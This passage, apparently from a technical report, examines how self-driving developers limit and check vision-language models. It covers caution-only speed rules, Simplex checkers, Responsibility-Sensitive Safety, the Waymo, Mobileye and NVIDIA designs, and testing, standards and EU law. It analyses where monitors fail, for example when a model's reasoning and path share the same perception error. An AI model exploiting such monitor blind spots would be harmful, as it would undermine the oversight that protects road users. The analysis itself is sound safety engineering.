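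Its argument starts from the pessimistic assumptions that each channel is only as good as a human driver and that every sensing failure causes a crash. In Germany in 2019, there was about one road death per 250 million kilometres driven. If a fatal crash required two independent channels to fail in the same kilometre, all the driving in Germany would produce one about every 80,000 years. With a correlation of 0.01 between the channels' failures, there would be about 30 deaths a year. This is still a hundredth of the actual toll, so separate channels remain attractive, but the 80,000-year figure depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

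Tesla is the best-known company that opposes adding other sensors to cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, and its engineers have argued publicly that people drive with their eyes, and that signs, lights and lane markings are designed to be seen. Any self-driving car has to interpret camera images anyway, because no other sensor can read a traffic light. In their view, a second type of sensor creates conflicts. When radar indicates an obstacle under a bridge and the camera shows an open road, the software has to choose between them, and a wrong choice makes the car brake for nothing or ignore a real hazard. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car, which gives the company more driving data to learn from.

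The comparison with human eyes shows that vision can be enough for driving, but not that today's software extracts what a person would from the same image. The point about conflicts is stronger, because a noisy sensor can make a merged list worse. However, if the radar is removed, the camera's errors remain, and there is no longer a disagreement between sensors to expose them. Both sides object to merging good and bad measurements into a single list, but one would keep the second sensor in its own channel and the other would remove it.

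Cameras can supply some geometry, either from two viewpoints or from the car's own movement, so a camera-only car could also check whether something solid is ahead. Bansal and colleagues chose lidar partly because its distance error grows in proportion to distance, while a stereo camera's error grows with the square of distance and is four times as large at 60 metres as at 30. A camera-only carmaker can still compare a VLM with a separately trained detector. This may catch a phantom cyclist that the VLM reported because of a prompt's wording, but it is much less likely to catch a pedestrian whom low sun has made invisible in the image.

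## Limiting what the model's output may do

Some errors will get past every comparison between captions, frames and sensors. A developer can prepare for them by limiting in advance how much the language model's output may influence the vehicle. The limit works even if nobody notices the error, because it applies to every output.

The table orders the limits by authority, using a cyclist beside a stopped van as the example.

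| The model may | If it misses the cyclist | If it invents a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Inform: its text goes to a screen or a log | No effect on the driving | No effect on the driving |
| Add caution: it can lower the speed, widen a gap or postpone a manoeuvre | The car drives as it would without the model | The car slows or waits for nothing |
| Propose: it outputs a plan that a simpler system can reject | The plan may run through her, and the simpler system can reject it only if it knows of her from another source | The plan brakes for nothing, and the simpler system will probably accept it, because braking seldom breaks a safety rule |
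| Drive: its plan goes straight to the steering and brakes | The car may hit her | The car brakes or swerves for nothing |

A model's authority depends on what its output can change, not on its place in the software. A model that only describes the scene has a great deal of authority if the planner deletes a radar track whenever the description leaves it out, while a model that gives driving advice has little if its advice can only lower the speed.

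### Permission to add caution

The second level is easy to enforce. The planner works out one safe speed from the other sensors and another from the model's output, then uses the lower of the two:

v = min(v_sensors, v_model)

Suppose radar and lidar have detected the cyclist, so the planner wants to pass the van at 30 km/h. The model misses the cyclist and describes the road as clear, which would allow 50 km/h. The car uses the lower of the two speeds, so the model's omission has no effect. If the planner had instead used the model's description to correct its own list of objects, the car would have sped up towards a cyclist it had already detected.

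The rule protects only people whom another sensor has found. If every sensor misses the cyclist too, both speeds are 50 km/h and the car drives past at 50, as it would without a language model. So the model's omissions cannot make the car more dangerous than it would be without the model, unless the developer relies on the model and therefore fits fewer sensors or lets the car drive faster.

A vehicle that obeys the lowest speed limit set by the model or its other sensors can still brake needlessly. If the model invents a pedestrian and lowers its limit to 15 km/h, the vehicle must slow to 15 km/h even if lidar detects nothing. A developer can limit this effect by letting the model reduce speed by at most 20 km/h, gently, and for only a few seconds unless another sensor confirms the object. These restrictions also weaken the vehicle's response when the model is right and the other sensors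 are wrong.

The rule also blocks some of the uses for which developers want a language model, because they require output that removes caution. When a truck carries traffic lights as cargo, the output should let the car ignore a red light its detector has found. When a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the output should let the car go. A developer could allow narrow exceptions, such as letting the model cancel a red light only if the map and the tracker confirm that the light is cargo. Under each exception, a mistake by the model could cause a collision, so each needs its own testing.

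### A simple checker and a fallback

At the third level, the model proposes a path and a simpler program decides whether the car may follow it. Control engineers call this arrangement Simplex. It has three parts:

1. A complex controller, such as a VLA, proposes a path. Nobody has to prove anything about the controller itself.
2. A checker tests the path against a few conditions, for example that it stays on the road, does not need more grip than the tyres have, and keeps a safe distance from every known object.
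3. If the path fails, a fallback takes over. It might brake within the lane or continue along the last path that passed.

The checker has to reject a path while the fallback can still stop the car in time. At 50 km/h, a fallback that brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 19 metres to stop, so a rejection 10 metres before the van comes too late. The checker therefore has to establish both that the next moment is free of collisions and that the car could still stop safely if the following path failed.

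Like the geometric check on lidar points, a Simplex checker is attractive because it can be short enough for engineers to analyse on paper. This advantage shrinks as the checker grows and disappears if the checker is itself a large neural network.

Whether the checker catches a missed object depends on where it gets its list of objects. Suppose a VLA misses a pedestrian and plans a path through her. If the checker's list comes from the same cameras and the same model, it will omit her too, and the path will pass because it keeps a safe distance from everything on the list. The lidar-based safety layer described in the previous section is a version of Simplex that avoids this problem, because it looks for solid obstacles in measurements the main software does not control.

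### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A program can check whether a car is keeping a safe distance only if "safe distance" has been defined. The best-known definition comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS expresses the legal duty of reasonable care mathematically. It aims to ensure that a car following the rules never causes a crash, but the car cannot avoid every crash. For example, if it is boxed in on a motorway, it can do nothing when a neighbouring car swerves into it.

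For two cars in the same lane, travelling in the same direction, the rear car must keep at least this distance:

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)}

Here

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ is the rear car's response time
- a_accel is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_min is the braking that the rear car is sure to apply afterwards
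- b_max is the hardest braking expected of the front car

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as expected, while the rear car speeds up for the whole response time and then brakes only moderately. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car covers.

As an illustration, suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with ρ = 0.5 s, a_accel = 3 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The required gap is 6.9 + 0.4 + 23.7 − 12.1 = 19 metres. If the front car is standing still, the last term is zero and the gap is 31 metres.

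When the gap becomes too small, RSS prescribes a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than a_accel until the response time is over, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules, including for two cars driving towards each other, where both have to brake.

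With a higher b_max, the proof covers more emergencies, but at an infinite value the formula requires the same gap behind a moving car as behind a parked one. In the example, the gap would grow from 19 to 31 metres, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help settle these values. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules, notes that the safe response may be quite harsh on comfort and fuel use.

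RSS handles several road users by computing the greatest acceleration each one allows and applying the lowest. This has the same structure as the rule for adding caution. An extra object on the list can only tighten the limit, and a missing one removes whatever limit it would have set. For a car approaching a stopped van at 50 km/h, the values above give:

| What the object list contains | Gap that RSS requires |
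|---|---|
| The van, correctly listed as stationary | 31 m |
| The van, wrongly listed as moving at 50 km/h | 19 m |
| No van, although one is there | None |
| A stationary van, although the road is empty | 31 m |

In the second row, the car can drive 12 metres too close and still satisfy the formula. In the third, it satisfies the formula until the moment of impact. The proof in the 2022 introduction excludes freak events, such as a falling comet, because nobody would hold the car responsible for them. The proof also doesn't cover a pedestrian the car fails to detect, but pedestrians are an ordinary part of traffic, and the car would be to blame for hitting one.

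RSS also cannot use a language model's description until another component supplies the missing distances and speeds.

One of the five principles behind RSS requires care wherever visibility is limited, which helps protect people whom no sensor has detected. A car can slow down beside a parked van in case someone steps out, without detecting the child behind it, as long as it has detected the van.

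Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors as a separate problem from planning. They want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect any object, and claim that this would let a developer show a rate of one death per billion hours with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. This method needs fewer hours because it multiplies the subsystems' small failure rates, which is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. As discussed in the previous section, that independence is hard to establish.

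### Waymo, Mobileye and NVIDIA

None of the three companies gives its language model direct, unchecked control of the vehicle, but they differ in how much they let the model do. Most of what follows comes from the companies themselves.

Waymo's VLM provides what the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls high-level semantic "hints". Waymo considers VLMs too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging where things are. Its vice president of onboard software told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an outside commentary based partly on Waymo's diagram, gives similar reasons for pairing the VLM with a second network, including that VLMs overlook some objects and invent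 others.

Waymo's VLM has more authority than the word "hints" suggests. Its output and the fused sensor data both enter a single decoder, a neural network that generates the vehicle's path. Waymo's conference slides show the VLM's internal signals and its text going into that decoder. A trained network can use these inputs to make the path more or less cautious, and nothing in the published design restricts the VLM to adding caution. Protection against a false hint therefore has to come from the decoder's training and from what happens to the path afterwards.

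The next step resembles Simplex, with a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer a "hard backstop", but also says it is AI-based and uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it is probably not the kind of short program that makes Simplex easy to analyse. It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo says the decoder that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, or on the same list of objects, a missed pedestrian could affect both the path and the check.

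Mobileye gives its language model less authority. The model is the slow advisory system described earlier, while a fast system with formal safety rules, presumably including RSS, controls anything urgent. In *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Schwiger reports from an earnings call that the model's guidance changes the planner's priorities. It may make the car more conservative, stop it from overtaking or make it more likely to give way. These examples all add caution, but Mobileye has not said that the guidance is limited to this.

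Mobileye says the slow system's decisions do not affect safety, but this is true only for dangers the fast system covers. In an example in Schwiger's report, a police officer blocks a lane and signals a car to wait or change course. The fast system avoids hitting the officer. But if the language model misses the signal, the car may drive round the officer into whatever he was keeping traffic away from.

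NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end AI model, which does most of the driving, alongside what NVIDIA calls a classical safety stack. At CES in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the switch between them. TechInformed's *CES 2026* quotes him as saying that when confidence is low, a "policy and safety evaluator" returns the car to "a simpler, safer guardrail system".

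This is close to the standard Simplex design, except that confidence triggers the switch. Mammen and colleagues found that a confidence score for NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 hardly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The evaluator in the car may use better signals, but a switch triggered by low confidence would miss confident errors. TechInformed describes Alpamayo itself as one of the two systems in the car, but Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* describes it as a teacher for smaller models, so the model on the road may differ from the one researchers have tested.

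The CLA's system is Level 2, so a human driver supervises both stacks. NVIDIA describes the same pairing in the new Mercedes-Benz S-Class as ready for Level 4. Without a supervising driver, the classical stack would have to catch errors that a driver might catch now.

Independent evidence about these checks is scarce. The CLA earned five stars from Euro NCAP, a European crash-test programme, and NVIDIA links the car's top safety award to the two-stack design. The rating covers the whole car, including how well it protects people in a crash, and does not measure how often the second stack corrects the first. Waymo reports 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers, depending on severity, over more than 170 million miles up to December 2025. That comparison is the company's own and covers the cars as a whole, so it does not show how much the validation layer contributes. Waymo's two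 posts, Mobileye's summary and NVIDIA's announcement of the CLA contain no catch rate or false-alarm rate for any of these checks.

### Comparing the stated reasoning with the path

When a VLA explains its driving in text, a monitor can also check whether the text matches the path. If the text is "change lane to the left" but the path stays in the lane, at least one of them is wrong. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that checks for such contradictions and tested it on 150 pairs of text and path that they recorded from Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs real drives.

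People first judged whether each text was reliable, without using the path. A reliable text had to cite only things visible in the scene, propose a safe manoeuvre and make sense. Fifty texts (33.3 per cent) failed. Of these, 43 were poorly grounded in the scene, 7 proposed something unsafe and 6 were illogical, with 6 texts failing on two counts. Texts about routine driving were reliable more often than texts about manoeuvres that required judgement. Of the 75 texts about keeping the lane, 61 were reliable, compared with 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 8 about yielding.

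The monitor then checked the 100 reliable texts. A language model judge scored how well each text agreed with the planned positions, from 1 to 5, and flagged scores of 1 or 2. Given only coordinates, the judge made mistakes on bends. In one case, the text described nudging left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. Within the lane, the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left, which matched the text. Adding the car's position relative to the lane raised the F1 score from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, depending on the judge.

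| Judge, with lane positions | F1 | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | 81% | 5% | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.78 | 81% | 9% | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.71 | 88% | 22% | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.65 | 88% | 30% | 0.10 s |

The catch and false-alarm rates are calculated from the published counts and apply to contradictions, which are not always dangerous. Jev is fast because it returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of generating text. It was the only judge that came close to the ten checks a second needed to cover every new path, but it also raised the most false alarms.

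Paths that contradicted their text were unsafe more often (7 of 26, or 27 per cent) than consistent ones (2 of 74, or 3 per cent). The monitor flagged all 7 unsafe paths that contradicted their text, whichever of the four judges it used. A simple rule that raised an alarm whenever another road user was within two seconds' reach flagged only 4 of the 9 unsafe paths, but also 33 of the 91 safe ones. Because only nine paths were unsafe, one or two different cases would change these percentages a good deal. Yu and colleagues also tested recorded plans, so nobody knows yet whether acting on the alarms would have made the driving safer.

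The monitor offers very little protection against missed and invented objects, because comparing a model's outputs with each other can reveal inconsistencies between them but not a perception error they share. Suppose Alpamayo misses a pedestrian, outputs that it will continue because the lane is clear, and plans a path straight ahead. The text and the path agree, but the car would hit the pedestrian. If it invents a pedestrian, outputs that it will stop for her, and plans a stop, the text and the path agree again.

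This problem does not appear in the study's results because people removed the unreliable texts before the monitor ran. Of the 17 unsafe paths among all 150 pairs, 8 came with texts that people had rejected, so the published scores cover only the other 9. A car would have no one to remove unreliable texts, and Yu and colleagues accept that it would have to screen the texts itself while driving. For the 43 texts with poor grounding, it would have to check whether the objects they mention are there, which is the original problem of detecting invented objects.

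### When an alarm justifies braking

A check produces suspicion, and the car still has to decide what to do about it. Let p be the probability that someone is in the path, C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real person and C_false the cost of braking for nobody. If braking always prevents the harm, the expected costs are:

- if the car brakes: (1 − p) × C_false
- if it does not: p × C_miss

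Braking is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing an object is 1,000 times as harmful as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever p, the probability that the object is real, exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. Taylor and colleagues use the same calculation to decide which doubtful detections to keep.

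Even with such a low threshold, an alarm may not justify braking, because p also depends on how rare the danger is. With its best judge, Yu and colleagues' monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones, so 28 per cent of its flags were right, far above the threshold. However, the researchers had picked scenes for variety. If one path in 10,000 were unsafe in ordinary driving and the monitor kept the same two rates, only about 0.04 per cent of its flags would be right, too few to justify hard braking.

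It might still justify something milder. Let r be the share of the harm that a response prevents. The threshold becomes

C_false / (C_false + r × C_miss)

Suitable responses can be worked out from invented penalties of 10,000 for missing a pedestrian, 10 for needless hard braking and 1 for needlessly easing off the accelerator. If hard braking prevents 90 per cent of the harm and easing off prevents 30 per cent, easing off is worthwhile when the probability that a pedestrian is there exceeds about 0.03 per cent, and hard braking is better above about 0.15 per cent. At 0.04 per cent, the car should ease off. Real penalties vary from moment to moment. Needless hard braking deserves a much higher penalty when a truck is close behind, for example.

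A developer can set the monitor's threshold to suit the response that a flag triggers. When the monitor flagged only the lowest score, between 77 and 88 per cent of its flags were correct, but it caught at most 42 per cent of the contradictions. Yu and colleagues suggest this setting for a disruptive response such as a fallback manoeuvre. When the monitor flagged every score up to 4, it caught at least 88 per cent of the contradictions, but more than half of its flags were wrong. They consider this setting suitable only for a minor response, such as saving the plan for an engineer to review.

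The calculation needs a believable value for p, which the confidence scores examined earlier do not provide. A developer would have to estimate p from how often past flags were right, with separate estimates for conditions such as night and rain.

### Alarms per hour

The threshold applies to a single alarm decision, but a car makes that decision repeatedly. At one check a second and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would produce the 36 false alarms an hour calculated earlier, or one every 100 seconds. Ten checks a second at the same rate would produce 360 an hour. To keep false alarms to one in ten hours of driving, a check that runs once a second would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.003 per cent.

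No language-model check described so far comes close to an acceptable false-alarm rate while still catching a useful share of errors. At one check a second, 18 false alarms on 91 safe paths would correspond to about 700 an hour. Ordinary roads might produce fewer false alarms than these varied scenes, but a car that slowed down 700 times an hour would in effect always drive slowly, so it would be more straightforward to lower its speed limit and remove the check.

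Requiring two flags in a row reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if they were independent, because whatever misled the check is often still in view a second later. With one check a second and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, independent false alarms would produce a pair 0.36 times an hour. If half of all false alarms repeat, there are 18 pairs an hour. Yu and colleagues tested this approach on successive plans a tenth of a second apart, with Qwen as the judge. False alarms fell from 16 to 2 among 67 consistent plans, as calculated from the published rates, but the catch rate also fell, from 88 to 60 per cent. The second check also adds delay. A car that checks once a second travels another 14 metres at 50 km/h before the second flag.

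A developer can also set the limit for a whole journey instead of a single check. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. A small network reads the model's internal signals and raises an alarm when a failure score crosses a threshold that changes during the task. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the chance of any false alarm during a successful run stays below a chosen level. The detector was more accurate than a VLM used to detect failures, and more than 2,000 times as fast. The guarantee requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, which is easier to arrange for an arm repeating known tasks than for a car that may meet snow mid-journey.

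### Slowing, stopping and handing over

Slowing down early is usually the best response to a weak alarm, because it has little downside and makes every later response more effective. With a half-second delay and braking of 5 m/s², a car needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 18 metres from 40 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, a car that has already slowed to 40 km/h stops in time, while one still travelling at 50 km/h hits her at about 28 km/h. Slowing also gives the car more time to check the alarm with its sensors, so it can speed up again if the pedestrian turns out to be a poster.

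Stopping makes sense when the evidence is strong or the path ahead is known to be blocked. It protects the person in front at some risk to whoever is behind, and a stationary car can itself become an obstacle, as the investigation of Cruise's robotaxis showed. A fallback that pulls over needs an object list to determine whether the kerb lane is free. If the alarm was triggered because that list was unreliable, the fallback has the same problem as the planner it replaced. The safest fallback depends as little as possible on the suspect information. For example, the car could brake gently in its current lane while a separate radar monitors the traffic behind.

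Handing over to a driver works only if a driver is present and has time to respond. At 50 km/h, a car travels 69 metres in the five seconds a driver might need to look up and understand the scene. A handover is then too slow for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, but still useful for roadworks that the car detects from a distance. Under driver assistance, the driver is already supposed to be watching, so an alarm can at most direct their attention to something. A Level 3 system has to keep driving safely until the driver responds. A Level 4 system has to reach a safe state by itself, although a remote operator may later help it resume driving.

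How many alarms are tolerable depends on how the vehicle responds to them. Passengers might not notice 36 slight reductions in speed an hour. Passengers would not accept 36 emergency stops an hour. If the vehicle asked the driver to take over 36 times an hour, the driver would end up doing most of the driving or ignoring the requests, including any that were necessary.

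## Testing, safety standards and law

A developer who has chosen a model, a check and a response still has to show that together they are safe enough for the road. Harm can come from errors that get past the check and from needless reactions to correct output:

expected harm per hour = W × (1 − c) × h_miss + K × f × h_alarm

Here W and K are the numbers of wrong and correct outputs per hour, c is the catch rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and the two h terms are the average harm from an uncaught error and from a false alarm. The formula assumes that every caught error leads to a response in time. A test of the model alone gives only W and K, so the developer needs separate evidence for everything else.

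### Qualifying a model before deployment

In *Towards Systematic Qualification*, published in September 2026, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues propose testing models before deployment and adding a runtime check afterwards:

1. Engineers fix a list of safety-relevant objects and rules for counting them.
2. People label a set of images by those rules, which produces the ground truth.
3. Each candidate model lists the objects in every image.
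4. A program matches synonyms and counts the differences from the ground truth.
5. A statistical test shows whether the candidates really differ.
6. The chosen model runs in the vehicle with a runtime check.

For step 5, the team used the Friedman test, which ranks the models on each image and tests whether the rankings could be due to chance. The chi-square value was 797.4, far too high for chance. Kendall's W measures the size of the difference, from 0 if the rankings cancel out to 1 if they are the same on every image. It was 797.4 / (1,000 × 2), or 0.40, a moderate effect. With 1,000 images, even a W of 0.01 or more would occur by chance only about once in 22,000 times.

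The test can help a developer choose between models, but it cannot show that the best one is good enough. The proposal sets no pass mark, and GPT-4.5-preview came first even though most of its lists contained an error.

The team ran the runtime check only on LLaVA, the weakest of the three models, so there are no results for the model that the qualification test would have selected. That test assessed GPT-4o, the runtime checker, only as a captioner, and skill at listing objects in images is weak evidence of skill at comparing lists.

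The study tested three older models on daytime images from one city, which limits its results more than its method. A carmaker could repeat the procedure with current models and images from its own cameras, including images taken at night and in rain. Once people had labelled the images, each repeat would take little further work because the comparison is automatic.

### How many scenes a test needs

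Suppose a model finds the pedestrian in all 1,000 scenes of a test. If the scenes are independent and the model's true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. The test therefore shows only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the model misses fewer than about three pedestrians in 1,000. At that rate, a car that encountered 100 relevant pedestrians a day would miss about two a week.

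If a system misses no objects in n scenes, the results support a miss rate below about 3/n. With one miss, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

| Miss rate to rule out | Scenes, if the model misses nobody | Scenes, if it misses one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

It is hard to get independent test images from video. Each nuScenes recording lasts 20 seconds, and images from the same recording often show the same people in the same light. If 1,000 images came from 50 recordings, 20 from each, and errors within a recording had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as only about 95 independent images under the formula for correlated votes. If the system missed nothing in them, the test would support a miss rate below 3.1 per cent, ten times the limit for 1,000 independent images.

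The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. A thousand daytime scenes do not measure the miss rate at night. If only 30 of them include a wheelchair user, detecting that person in all 30 supports a miss rate below about 10 per cent for wheelchair users. A developer who needs a low miss rate in every condition has to test each one separately.

### Testing the check on the model's own errors

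An easy way to test a check is to delete objects from correct descriptions and count how many deletions it catches. Bansal and colleagues did something similar when they removed a stationary vehicle from Apollo's object list. Deletion tests show that the mechanism works, but random deletion mostly removes objects in plain view, while a real model tends to miss people who are harder to perceive. The check will therefore catch a larger share of the deletions than of the model's real misses.

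If a model misses 1 per cent of pedestrians, an engineer needs about 30,000 labelled scenes with a pedestrian to collect 300 real misses for testing the check. If the check catches all 300, it probably misses fewer than 1 per cent of such errors, so the model and check together probably miss fewer than about 0.01 per cent of pedestrians. Testing them as one system on 30,000 scenes, with no uncaught miss, would support the same figure. Testing them separately therefore takes just as many scenes, but it shows which part needs work.

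The labels used to test a check for missed people have to come from something other than the check itself, such as human labellers who can also use later frames. Using lidar data to search recorded drives for people the model left out would reduce the labelling work, but it would find only the misses that lidar can detect, so a lidar-based check tested on them would appear nearly perfect.

A model update can change the catch rate even if nobody touches the check. Suppose the check catches 95 per cent of misses in plain view and 40 per cent of those involving half-hidden people, and an update removes three quarters of the first kind and none of the second:

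| Per 10,000 pedestrians | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in plain view | 80 | 20 |
| Missed when half-hidden | 20 | 20 |
| Caught by the check | 84 | 27 |
| Not caught | 16 | 13 |
| Catch rate | 84% | 68% |

The model now makes 60 per cent fewer errors, but only about a fifth fewer get past the check. An engineer who applied the old catch rate to the new model would expect about 6 uncaught misses, half the real number.

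The system also needs retesting when its prompts or output format change. The 2026 study used different images, prompts and output format from the 2024 study, and GPT-4o flagged far more of LLaVA's output. A carmaker that uses a cloud model therefore needs a contract that prevents the supplier from changing the model version without notice.

Replaying recorded drives through the old and new versions of a model can reduce the labeling needed to retest it after an update. Where the two versions give the same output, the update has not changed the number of errors, so people need to label only the scenes where the outputs differ. Developers should also keep some scenes hidden from the team that improves the model, because a model tuned repeatedly on one test set can score better on that set without getting better on the road.

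### Four safety standards

The automotive standards divide the problem by the cause of the harm. Suppose a car hits a cyclist whom its VLM left out.

| Standard | What it asks for | A cause it would address | Where a VLM fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Control of faults in electrical and electronic systems | Faulty memory corrupts the camera image | The model can miss her with every part working as designed |
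| ISO 21448:2022 | Control of harm that arises without a fault | Low sun hides her from the camera | The conditions that trigger errors may include the wording of a prompt |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | A safety process for AI, from requirements and data to operation | The training images showed too few cyclists beside vans | A carmaker that buys a model may be unable to inspect its training data |
| UL 4600 | A safety case: a structured argument, with evidence, that an autonomous vehicle is acceptably safe | The developer wrongly assumed that lidar would find her | The argument needs error rates that few developers have measured |

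The ISO editions cited here are those listed in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, a review from January 2026. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, 2026) lists the 2022 edition of UL 4600, but a third edition followed in 2023. According to its comparison of standards, ISO 26262 covers none of five weaknesses of neural networks, which include poor robustness and poor generalisation to new situations.

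ISO 26262 still matters for the computer that runs the model and for the check. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) gives autonomous-driving perception as an example of D and argues that a runtime monitor can serve as a "safety mechanism", the standard's term for a part that detects or controls a failure. Engineers would have to show that the monitor itself is reliable, so a short geometric program suits this role much better than a language model.

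ISO 21448 is the standard that most closely fits an ordinary failure to detect a pedestrian. Developers who follow it look for situations in which a function falls short and reduce the risk from situations they have not yet thought of. This is difficult for any camera system, and more so for a VLM installed to handle the unexpected.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds AI-specific work to both. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes the first step as deciding which parts of a system ISO 26262 still covers and which need ISO/PAS 8800. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive the AI's safety requirements from sources including shortcomings found during operation and a definition of its possible inputs. An instruction to "notice anything unusual" is harder to turn into requirements than a seven-item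 object list.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 "currently incomplete" for language models in vehicles. Its concerns include latency and the split between upstream and downstream assurance. Upstream assurance depends on the company that trains the model, while the carmaker can provide downstream assurance without access to the model's internals. Runtime safeguards are downstream measures, so they are among the few that a carmaker can build and test by itself.

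Mahawatta Dona and colleagues place driving functions that use vision-language models outside the scope of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, because the standards give little concrete guidance on testing them. But a standard can apply to a system without giving detailed guidance on how to test it. The analysis they cite dates from 2018 and predates both ISO/PAS 8800 and the current edition of ISO 21448.

*Taming Silent Failures* also proposes logging the monitor's alarms and using them to improve the model, in line with ISO/PAS 8800's call for continuous monitoring. The log would omit any error the monitor fails to flag, such as a pedestrian missed by both the model and the monitor, so a log with few entries may mean either that the model is good or that the monitor is poor. Developers can find out which by having people label a random sample of drives without alarms.

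### The EU AI Act and type-approved vehicles

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also state that a VLM used as a safety component must comply with the high-risk classification rules in Article 6 of the EU AI Act, and that its provider must then satisfy Chapter III. They cite Articles 9 to 15, which cover areas such as risk management, logging and accuracy, and Article 72, which covers monitoring after sale. A car's perception system probably is high-risk under Article 6, but these duties do not follow from that classification.

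The Act defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, amended the definition to exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience or user assistance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

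The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list false negatives, false positives and timing errors as possible failures. In their vehicle example, a lane-assistance system counts as a safety component because it could steer into a collision, even if its maker intended it only to improve the user's experience. A VLM that can make the car drive into a cyclist seems to meet the same test, but one that only writes to a log would not. The draft also treats supervising another safety system as a safety function, so an AI checker could itself be a safety component.

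High-risk status also requires that the product undergo a third-party conformity assessment. A car probably meets this condition, because an authority must approve it before its maker can sell it in the EU.

Article 2(2) then limits what high-risk status means for cars. It covers products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include Regulations 2018/858 and 2019/2144, the two main EU laws on vehicle approval, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*. For these products, the amended article applies only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112, plus some rules on supervised trials under certain conditions, so Articles 9 to 15 and Article 72 do not apply. The wording before the 2026 amendment, as described in the draft guidelines, was also limited to Article 6(1) and a few closing articles.

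A VLM provider therefore has no direct duty to satisfy Chapter III for type-approved vehicles. The same requirements may still apply to carmakers through vehicle law. *Article 109* and *Article 107* of the Act require the European Commission to take Chapter III, Section 2, into account when it adopts certain new vehicle rules on AI safety components. That section contains Articles 8 to 15, so Article 72 would not apply to carmakers this way either.

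The phrase "take into account" leaves the Commission some freedom over the details, and neither article sets a deadline. The amending regulation moves the date for high-risk rules on regulated products to 2 August 2028, but this does not make Articles 9 to 15 apply directly to cars. Article 60a covers trials on real roads, which member states may allow under their own detailed frameworks.

Under Article 25, a supplier of an AI model for a high-risk system must agree in writing on what information and technical access it will provide. Because of the exception, that article does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, so a carmaker that buys a VLM has to negotiate for test results and notice of updates. Separate rules in Chapter V cover suppliers of general-purpose models.

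The qualification test could still help a carmaker prepare for future vehicle rules on accuracy and documentation, but it does not show compliance with an existing duty.

### UN, US and Chinese rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts, UN Regulation 185 and a Global Technical Regulation, written for countries with different approval systems.

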